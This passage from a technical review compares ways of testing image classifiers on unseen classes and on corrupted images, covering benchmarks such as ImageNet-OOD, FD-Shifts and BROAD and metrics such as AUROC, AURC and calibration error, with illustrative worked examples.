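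The scores are easier to compare if researchers also run the corruption test on the network that had a class withheld, using corrupted images of the classes it was trained on. This needs no extra training, but the resulting score can't be compared directly with published scores for networks trained on every class.

### Unseen classes that also look different

Ahmed and Courville show that a detector can succeed with very little information about objects when the unseen classes come from another dataset. They fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 and used it to measure how typical an image's pixels were. On four of five test sets made from other datasets, this detector had an average precision of 97% to nearly 100%. On withheld CIFAR-10 classes its average precision was 11.2%, where chance is 10%. Only part of that gap comes from the different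 chance levels, since chance would be 50% for another dataset with as many images as the CIFAR-10 test set.

They recommend withholding each class of a dataset in turn, which keeps the source of the images the same. *ImageNet-OOD* is an alternative that needs no retraining for networks already trained on ImageNet. It contains 31,807 images from 637 classes in the larger ImageNet database, whose makers collected all the images in the same way.

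To build the unseen-class test, researchers first removed the 1,000 standard classes, along with every broader or narrower category. They also removed all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently. "Herbivore", for instance, contains pictures of cattle but isn't listed as a broader category of "cattle". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can distinguish from the standard ones by eye, and six more checking for mislabelled images. They excluded "aqualung", for example, because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a standard class.

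The table compares AUROCs on this dataset with those on OpenImage-O, a set of unseen classes from another source. Each figure is an average over 13 networks.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.846 | 0.798 |
| Maximum logit | 0.879 | 0.805 |
| Max-Cosine | 0.858 | 0.807 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 |
| ASH-B | 0.901 | 0.795 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH-B is the best of the newer detectors and beats softmax confidence by 0.055. On ImageNet-OOD, the largest lead by any newer detector is 0.009, and ASH-B does slightly worse than softmax confidence. Much of the apparent progress at detecting new classes may therefore have been progress at detecting images from a different source. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two datasets also contain different classes, and ImageNet-OOD excludes all animals and plants, including some of the hardest lookalikes.

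A further experiment, which compared ImageNet-OOD's unseen classes with ImageNet-R's drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes, supports the explanation. The researchers divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance from the closest ImageNet image, measured in the features of a network that had not trained on ImageNet. At similar distances, the newer detectors they tested still separated the renditions from ordinary images more easily than they separated the unseen classes. For softmax confidence, the difference was not statistically significant. Matching images by distance can't guarantee an equal change in difficulty, since the distances might differ in another network's features.

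Using a single source reduces the mixing of semantic and covariate shifts but doesn't remove it. In IS-OOD, 33% of the images at the highest semantic level are also in the top three covariate levels, compared with 63 of about a million images at the lowest semantic level. Some of this correlation may arise because CLIP doesn't fully separate content from style, but some is to be expected because subjects tend to appear in particular settings, such as fish in water.

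Long and colleagues used generated images to try to break the correlation. They combined object names with 51 styles, such as film noir and papercut, and made 5,000 images for each group. This balanced the two shifts but added a third, because generated images have patterns of their own that a detector can pick up. The effect of each semantic level on softmax confidence fell from 0.056 to 0.023. Larger style changes also made unseen classes slightly easier to detect with softmax confidence, whereas covariate shift had made them harder to detect in real photographs. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style obscures the object, while an extreme one looks unfamiliar.

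### How many independent results there are

Suppose a robust network beats an ordinary one on all 75 sets in ImageNet-C and on all three classes that an experimenter withholds. If each result were an independent coin toss, the chance of 75 wins in a row would be less than one in $10^{22}$, while the chance of three in a row would be one in eight. On that assumption, the corruption result looks much stronger.

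But the 75 results all come from the same two networks and the same photographs. If one training run happened to produce a network that relies less than usual on fine texture, that network might do better on dozens of the sets at once. When $n$ results are equally variable and every pair has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

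independent results. With 75 sets and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. The real correlation will differ from one comparison to another, and an experimenter can estimate it by training each network several times.

The corruptions also overlap. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by training one network on images with corruption $c_1$, another on images with $c_2$, and a third on clean images. A network's robustness $R$ to a corruption is its accuracy on the corrupted images divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is then

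$$O = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{std}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the networks trained on each corruption and "std" is the one trained on clean images. Say the ordinary network keeps 40% of its accuracy under either corruption, and training on a corruption raises that to 90%. If training on $c_1$ also raises robustness to $c_2$ to 80%, and training on $c_2$ raises robustness to $c_1$ to 70%, the overlap is $\frac{1}{2}(0.4/0.5 + 0.3/0.5)$, or 0.7.

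Laugros and colleagues found that the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression in ImageNet-C overlap substantially. They put the three noises, four blurs and pixelation in one group and the other seven corruptions in another. ANT, a network trained to resist noise, reduced corruption error by 21 points in the first group and 5 in the second, an average of 13.5 points over all 15 corruptions. If the eight corruptions in the first group were so alike that they should count as one, the average reduction would be only 7 points.

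Laugros and colleagues propose adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with those already there. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) similarly warns against including corruptions that overlap with the rest much more than others do. This advice is sensible for measuring general robustness, but someone whose camera mostly produces blurred images may have good reason to give blur more weight.

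Scores on withheld classes vary widely from class to class, and there are few classes to average over. With one CIFAR-10 class withheld at a time, Ahmed and Courville got an average precision of 14% for automobiles and 49% for deer. The average over all ten classes was 35%, but it would have been 22% over only automobiles, dogs and trucks, and 46% over only airplanes, birds and deer. Repeating the training doesn't reveal this variation. Over three runs with the same class withheld, the standard deviation was never more than 1.3 points.

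Yang and colleagues withheld only three classes from each of their datasets except MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the NCG accuracy of ordinary networks averaged 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between classes. If the three classes were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the average over all possible classes would run from about 0.02 to 0.46.

The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Comparing two networks on the same withheld class removes most of the variation between classes. Networks trained with TRADES at radius 2 had significantly higher NCG accuracy in pixel space for all 19 withheld classes across the four datasets, including the three from ImgNet100, where both averages round to 0.04.

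On a small dataset, an experimenter can withhold each class in turn. For corruptions, it helps to train each network several times and report results by type of corruption. When estimating uncertainty by resampling photographs, the experimenter should keep all the corrupted copies of a photograph together, so that they don't count as separate photographs.

### Crossing the two tests in one experiment

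A two-by-two design avoids several of these problems. The experimenter trains one network on 90 of a dataset's 100 classes, without augmentations that resemble the test corruption. Training the network from scratch ensures that it has not seen the withheld classes in pretraining. The network classifies new images of the 90 known classes and the 10 withheld ones, each in a clean and a corrupted version. The system rejects images whose softmax confidence is below a cut-off. The experimenter sets this cut-off so that the system rejects 5% of clean images from known classes, and uses it for all four sets. Here are made-up percentages of images rejected in each set.

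| | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 90 known classes | 5 | 15 |
| 10 withheld classes | 50 | 65 |

Corruption raises rejection of known classes by 10 points. On clean images, rejection is 45 points higher for withheld classes than for known ones. If the two effects simply added up, the system would reject 60% of corrupted images from withheld classes. It rejects 65%, so the interaction is

$$(65 - 50) - (15 - 5) = 5 \text{ points}$$

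and corruption seems to matter more for withheld classes. But that conclusion depends on the scale. The odds of rejection, which are the rejected images divided by the accepted ones, rise from 5/95 to 15/85 for known classes, an increase by a factor of 3.4. For withheld classes they rise from 50/50 to 65/35, a factor of only 1.9. By this measure, corruption matters less for withheld classes. A rejection rate of 55% in the last cell would give a clearer result, because the interaction would then be negative on both scales.

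Even when both tests use the same network, measure and source of images, the desired behaviour differs. Rejecting a corrupted image of a known class is good if the classifier labelled it wrongly and bad if it labelled it correctly, so the experimenter also needs to record accuracy. Suppose the system rejects 15 of every 100 such images, nine that it had labelled wrongly and six that it had labelled correctly. Of the 85 it accepts, 74 have the right label and 11 have a wrong one.

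*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* proposes outlier-aware accuracy, which can combine these outcomes in one number. It is the share of all images that are either from known classes and both accepted and labeled correctly, or from unseen classes and rejected. With equal numbers of corrupted images from known and unseen classes, the result is (74 + 65)/200, or about 0.70. With ten known-class images for every unseen-class image, it is 0.73. The score also depends on the cut-off for rejecting images.

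One weakness of the design is that the known and withheld rows contain different classes. The ten withheld classes might have received low confidence even if the network had trained on them. To correct for this, an experimenter can divide the 100 classes into ten groups and train ten networks, withholding a different group from each. Each test photograph then belongs to a known class for nine of the networks and to an unseen class for the other. The experimenter should also try several groupings, because withholding automobiles and trucks together removes the class that the network would most easily mistake each for.

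The design still doesn't put the two shifts on a common scale, so the 45-point and 10-point effects don't show that new classes are generally a bigger challenge than corruption. More severe corruption might raise rejection of known images from 15% to 60%, while withholding only classes that closely resemble the known ones might lower rejection of clean unseen images from 50% to 20%. Testing several corruption severities and several semantic distances would give a curve for each shift, but it would not establish which severity corresponds to which distance.

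For a particular use, both scores can be converted to a common unit, such as the number of wrong answers that the system accepts. Suppose a wildlife camera takes 1,000 foggy pictures of known species for every 100 clear pictures of new ones. With the made-up rates above, the system would accept about 110 wrong answers because of fog and 50 because of new species, even though it is far more likely to accept a wrong answer on a single picture of a new species than on a single foggy one.

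## What studies that ran both tests found

A good result on unseen classes might predict a good result on corrupted images when researchers compare networks but not when they compare confidence scores, or the reverse. Most scores don't change the network's labels, so accuracy on corrupted images depends on the network. Scores differ only in how they rank images, and a score that ranks them well in the unseen-class test may rank them badly in the corrupted-image test.

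### Ensembles, temperature scaling and the last layer

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran both tests in an early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which compared ways to make a network's confidence more trustworthy. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with 16 types of corruption at five severities, and on photographs of house numbers.

For corrupted images, they measured accuracy and the expected calibration error. To compute this error, the experimenter sorts $N$ images into groups $B_s$ by confidence, then averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each group:

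$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_s) - \text{conf}(B_s) \right|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 images have an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, and the other 40 have 0.5 for both. The error is then 0.06. Images of house numbers have no correct label here, so the measure for them was the entropy of the output, which is highest when all classes get the same probability.

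| Method | How it works | Corrupted images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | averages the outputs of ten separately trained networks | most accurate, and best calibrated under severe corruption | high entropy |
| Temperature scaling | divides all logits by one number, chosen on clean images | well calibrated only under mild corruption | highest entropy |
| Last-layer dropout | switches off random features before the last layer and averages many predictions | worse than an ordinary network | worse than an ordinary network |

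The two tests agree about ensembles and last-layer dropout. They appear to disagree about temperature scaling, which produces high entropy on house numbers. That high entropy is weak evidence that temperature scaling can detect house numbers, because dividing the logits also lowers confidence on ordinary images. With only two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of the confidences, so the AUROC would stay the same.

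Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or severe corruption, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from having more weights. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

Images of house numbers also differ from CIFAR-10 images in more than their categories. Ovadia and colleagues withheld no classes in their image experiments, but in a text experiment they trained networks on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on ten others. Ensembles were the only method with consistently higher entropy on the withheld topics, so their advantage isn't limited to inputs from a different source.

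### Wrong answers instead of outliers

Jaeger and colleagues use one measure for both tests in a benchmark called FD-Shifts. They score detectors against a failure label, which records whether the classifier was wrong. They object to using an outlier label, which records whether an image comes from a shifted distribution, because nobody can say exactly how much blur makes a photograph an outlier and because a developer usually wants to catch the classifier's mistakes.

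A system that rejects low-confidence images has a coverage, the share of images it accepts, and a risk, the share of accepted images with a wrong label. Lowering the cut-off raises the coverage and usually the risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \sum_{t} (c_t - c_{t-1}) \, \frac{r_t + r_{t-1}}{2}$$

where $c_t$ and $r_t$ are the coverage and risk at each successive cut-off. Lower is better. The table gives three made-up results on four images, with the AURC multiplied by 1,000, as in FD-Shifts.

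| Answers, from most to least confident | Accuracy | AUROC for right against wrong | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right, right, wrong | 75% | 1.00 | 31 |
| right, right, wrong, right | 75% | 0.67 | 115 |
| right, right, wrong, wrong | 50% | 1.00 | 146 |

The last classifier has a perfect AUROC because its mistakes are easy to find, but it makes twice as many mistakes as the others and has the worst AURC of the three.

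For unseen classes, every answer counts as a failure. FD-Shifts leaves out the known-class images that the classifier mislabels, to keep the focus on the new classes. If a share $p$ of the remaining images comes from known classes, a perfect score accepts all of those first. The risk is zero up to a coverage of $p$ and $1 - p/c$ beyond it, so the lowest possible AURC is

$$\int_p^1 \left(1 - \frac{p}{c}\right) dc = 1 - p + p \ln p$$

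With the test-set sizes in FD-Shifts, this is about 190 for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 classes. It is about 417 with house numbers, because there are more of those images. An AURC of 238 on new classes and 69 on corruptions therefore doesn't show that new classes are harder to handle. In the next table, only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Test of a transformer trained on CIFAR-100 | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
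|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
| Withheld subclasses of known classes | 70.0 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-10 classes | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| House numbers | 456 | 452 | 470 |

Softmax confidence is the best of the three on corrupted images and the worst on CIFAR-10 classes. Mahalanobis, which measures distance from the training features, shows the opposite pattern. But it does worse than softmax on other new classes, including house numbers and, by 360 to 267, withheld classes in a set of wildlife photographs.

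Part of the difference between the softmax and Mahalanobis scores may come from the networks they were computed on. Jaeger and colleagues chose training settings separately for each score, so on CIFAR-100 the transformer used for softmax was trained with dropout and the one used for Mahalanobis without it. The comparison is fair for someone choosing a complete system, but computing both scores on one network would give better evidence about the scores themselves.

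A plausible explanation for the reversal between softmax confidence and the maximum logit is that softmax depends on the gaps between logits, which the maximum logit ignores. Suppose a blurred cat has logits of 10 for "cat", 9 for "dog" and 0 for "horse", while a fox, an unseen class, has 1, 6 and 0. Softmax gives the cat a confidence of 0.73 and the fox 0.99, but the maximum logit is higher for the cat. The maximum logit is therefore better at rejecting the fox, while softmax is better at showing that "cat" might be a mistake, because the logit for "dog" is almost as high. Corruption often makes known classes harder to tell apart, which would favour softmax when the goal is to find wrong answers.

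None of the published alternatives tested in FD-Shifts beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts. Other studies may have underrated softmax because of rounding. At the usual 32-bit precision, many of a transformer's highest confidences round to exactly 1, so they can't be used to rank those images. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on ordinary test images from 0.859 to 0.949.

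### Corrupted images as things to detect

Guille-Escuret and colleagues use outlier labels in their benchmark, BROAD. Detectors have to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from several kinds of unusual image, including three sets of novel classes and four corruptions: blur, noise, snow and increased brightness. All four are at severity 5, so the results don't cover mild corruption. The table gives AUROCs.

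| Score | Novel classes, transformer | Corruptions, transformer | Novel classes, ResNet-50 | Corruptions, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.906 | 0.786 | 0.673 | 0.867 |
| Maximum logit | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.737 | 0.909 |
| ViM | 0.958 | 0.798 | 0.816 | 0.870 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.833 | 0.723 | 0.752 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.956 | 0.727 | 0.894 |

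With the transformer, ViM's AUROC is 0.066 higher than all-layer Mahalanobis's on novel classes and 0.158 lower on corruptions. The choice of layers matters as much as the choice of method, since last-layer Mahalanobis performs best on novel classes but far worse than the all-layer version on corruptions. Earlier layers may keep information about noise and blur that the last layer discards. But the first block is not enough on its own, since Mahalanobis on that block had an AUROC of 0.315 on corruptions, well below chance.

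Across all 17 existing scores in BROAD, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.30 for the transformer and 0.55 for ResNet-50. The 0.30 depends on a few scores that did badly on novel classes. Among the 13 scores with an AUROC of at least 0.89 on novel classes with the transformer, the correlation is about zero, so their ranking on novel classes did not predict their ranking on corrupted images. Several of these scores are variants of one another, so they amount to fewer than 13 independent examples.

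Which test looks harder depends on the network. Softmax confidence detects corruptions better than novel classes with ResNet-50, but the reverse is true with the transformer. This may be partly because the images in ImageNet-O, one of the three novel-class sets, were chosen to be hard for ResNet-50. If ResNet-50's AUROC on ImageNet-O were 0.30, its average on the other two sets would be 0.86, about the same as on corruptions.

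The transformer's lower AUROC on corruptions isn't necessarily a weakness either, because robustness can itself lower the score. A network that recognises a dog as easily in a snowy image as in a clear one would be about equally confident on both, so its AUROC for detecting snow would be near 0.5.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues also ran a version meant to measure error detection, and the methods' relative performance was much the same as before. They conclude that developers may not have to choose between detecting corruption and detecting the errors it causes. But this version compares corrupted images that the network misclassifies with clean images that it classifies correctly. It leaves out corrupted images that the network classifies correctly, which are the ones where the two goals conflict. A detector that rejected all corrupted images and no clean ones would get a perfect result in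 both versions, however many correct answers it discarded.

A more recent comparison found closer agreement between the two tests. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, tested ten scores with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The test images were CIFAR-10-C and five foreign datasets, including house numbers, textures and scenes. The rank correlation between the scores' AUROCs on the two tests was 0.76.

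The energy score and ASH perform best on both tests. The energy score, $\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, is usually close to the maximum logit. For logits of 4, 1 and 0, it is 4.07. ASH removes small features before computing the energy. The two tests may agree partly because the images of unseen classes come from other datasets and, like corrupted images, differ from CIFAR-10 in style and quality.

The new score in *TASTE* is meant to respond only to changes that matter to the classifier. It is based on

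$$\Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability for the label it chose, $p$ is the density of the training images and $\Delta f$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $f$. The expression averages zero over the training distribution for a fixed $f$. When the distribution shifts, the average moves away from zero to the extent that the shift is in directions that change $f$. With handwritten digits, the score stayed near zero when Kozyra and Reinert moved the digits sideways, which didn't affect accuracy. It rose when they rotated the digits, which did.

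CIFAR-10-C is a poor test of this idea because every corrupted image counts as an outlier, even if the classifier labels it correctly. A score designed to ignore harmless corruption would therefore do worse on this test when it works as intended. TASTE's ranking also depends on the metric. By AUROC, it ranks third on corruptions and seventh on foreign datasets, but it has the lowest FPR95 on both.

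### Corrupted images as things to accept

Full-spectrum detection treats corrupted images in the opposite way. Images of known classes count as inliers whether they are clean or shifted, and a detector should reject only images of new classes. The AUROC is then a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{full}} = w \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{shifted}}$$

where $w$ is the share of known-class images that are clean. The second term measures how well the score separates shifted images of known classes from images of new ones.

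*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports results for over 20 scores in this setting. The table compares the results for six of them with their results on the standard test, where all known-class images are clean. Both columns are average AUROCs for ResNet-50 on the same five sets of new classes.

| Score | What it does | Standard | Full-spectrum |
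|---|---|---|---|
| ASH | removes small features and enlarges the rest | 0.897 | 0.763 |
| ReAct | limits very large features | 0.872 | 0.736 |
| RAS | gives the features a standard set of values | 0.866 | 0.703 |
| GEN | uses only the largest softmax probabilities | 0.846 | 0.677 |
| Energy | uses all logits, with no change to the features | 0.840 | 0.667 |
| DICE | ignores the less important weights | 0.838 | 0.714 |

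The ranking stays mostly the same, except that DICE moves from sixth to third. The drop in AUROC is more worrying. If half of the known-class images were shifted, the energy score's AUROC for separating known-class images from new classes would be only 0.49, no better than chance, and ASH's would be 0.63. Corruption may not cause the whole drop, because the definition of shifted images covers any covariate shift.

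New classes that resemble known ones are even harder to detect. In a 200-class version of the test, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.476 on SSB-Hard, a set of such classes, so images of new classes tended to score slightly higher than the mix of clean and shifted images of known classes.

Ranked activation shift (RAS), the paper's own method, helps test one explanation for the drop. It sorts an image's features by size and replaces each with the average value at that rank in ordinary images. If the averages are 3, 1 and 0.5, features of 5, 0 and 2 become 3, 0.5 and 1. Every image ends up with the same values in a different order, so the overall size of its features can't affect the score. If shifted images of known classes looked new mainly because their features were smaller, RAS should have lost much less than the energy score, but it lost 0.163, compared with 0.174 for the energy score.

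Guglielmo and Masana also checked whether such methods affect the classifier's labels on CIFAR-10-C. On average, accuracy stayed about the same as without them. A developer can therefore change the score to detect new classes better without changing how well the network classifies corrupted images.

Full-spectrum AUROC rewards accepting a corrupted image of a known class even if the classifier has mislabelled it, and ResNet-50 mislabels most of ImageNet-C. A detector that is good at catching wrong answers would reject those images and score worse as a result. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han propose outlier-aware accuracy, which avoids this problem by counting an accepted image as a success only if the classifier labelled it correctly.

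### Do better networks do better on both tests?

A more accurate network often improves on both tests. In FD-Shifts, replacing a small convolutional network with a pre-trained transformer raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73% to 92%. With softmax confidence, the AURC fell from 289 to 69 on corrupted images and from 312 to 238 on unseen classes from CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94% to 99% and cut the AURC on corruptions from 93 to under 10. But the AURC on TinyImageNet, which counts as a set of new classes, rose from 198 to 208. TinyImageNet includes several breeds of cat and types of car, so some of the answers counted as the transformer's mistakes may be confident and correct. The transformer had also trained on ImageNet, the source of TinyImageNet's images, so these classes were not strictly unseen.

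Results for five ImageNet networks in Guglielmo and Masana show that their ranking can depend a lot on which score is used. The AUROCs are for new classes on the standard test.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Energy | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 0.840 | 0.866 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.8 | 0.768 | 0.838 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1 | 0.724 | 0.815 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 0.694 | 0.833 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.7 | 0.594 | 0.849 |

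With the energy score, each more accurate network is worse at detecting new classes, while RAS shows no clear trend. If the networks that are more accurate on clean images are also more accurate on corrupted ones, as is usual, the energy score would rank them in roughly the opposite order to a corruption test. Five networks are too few to establish a general rule, and they also differ in design and training, but the pattern is consistent with the decline at high accuracy in *One Model, Many Behaviors*.

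Even when networks do rank similarly on both tests, clean accuracy could be the common cause. One way to check is to compute a partial correlation, which removes the part that clean accuracy explains. If $r_{uc}$ is the correlation between results on unseen classes and on corruptions, and $r_{ua}$ and $r_{ca}$ are their correlations with clean accuracy, it is

$$r_{uc \cdot a} = \frac{r_{uc} - r_{ua}\, r_{ca}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ua}^2)(1 - r_{ca}^2)}}$$

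Suppose clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.8 with unseen-class results and 0.9 with corruption results. If the two tests had a correlation of 0.72 with each other, their partial correlation, controlling for clean accuracy, would be zero. Once we knew a network's clean accuracy, its result on one test would not help us predict its result on the other.

None of the studies above was designed to separate the tests from clean accuracy in this way, which would require running both tests on many networks. Ovadia and colleagues do report one result that clean accuracy can't explain. On handwritten digits, they tried stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight and averages predictions over them. It had the lowest clean accuracy of all their methods, but its probabilities were the most accurate when they strongly rotated or shifted the digits, and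 its entropy was higher on images of letters, which have no correct label among the digits.

Averaging over uncertain weights may therefore help on both tests, as averaging over an ensemble does. But variational inference did not keep its advantage on larger problems. Ensembles did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Ovadia and colleagues found it difficult to get variational inference working on ImageNet at all.
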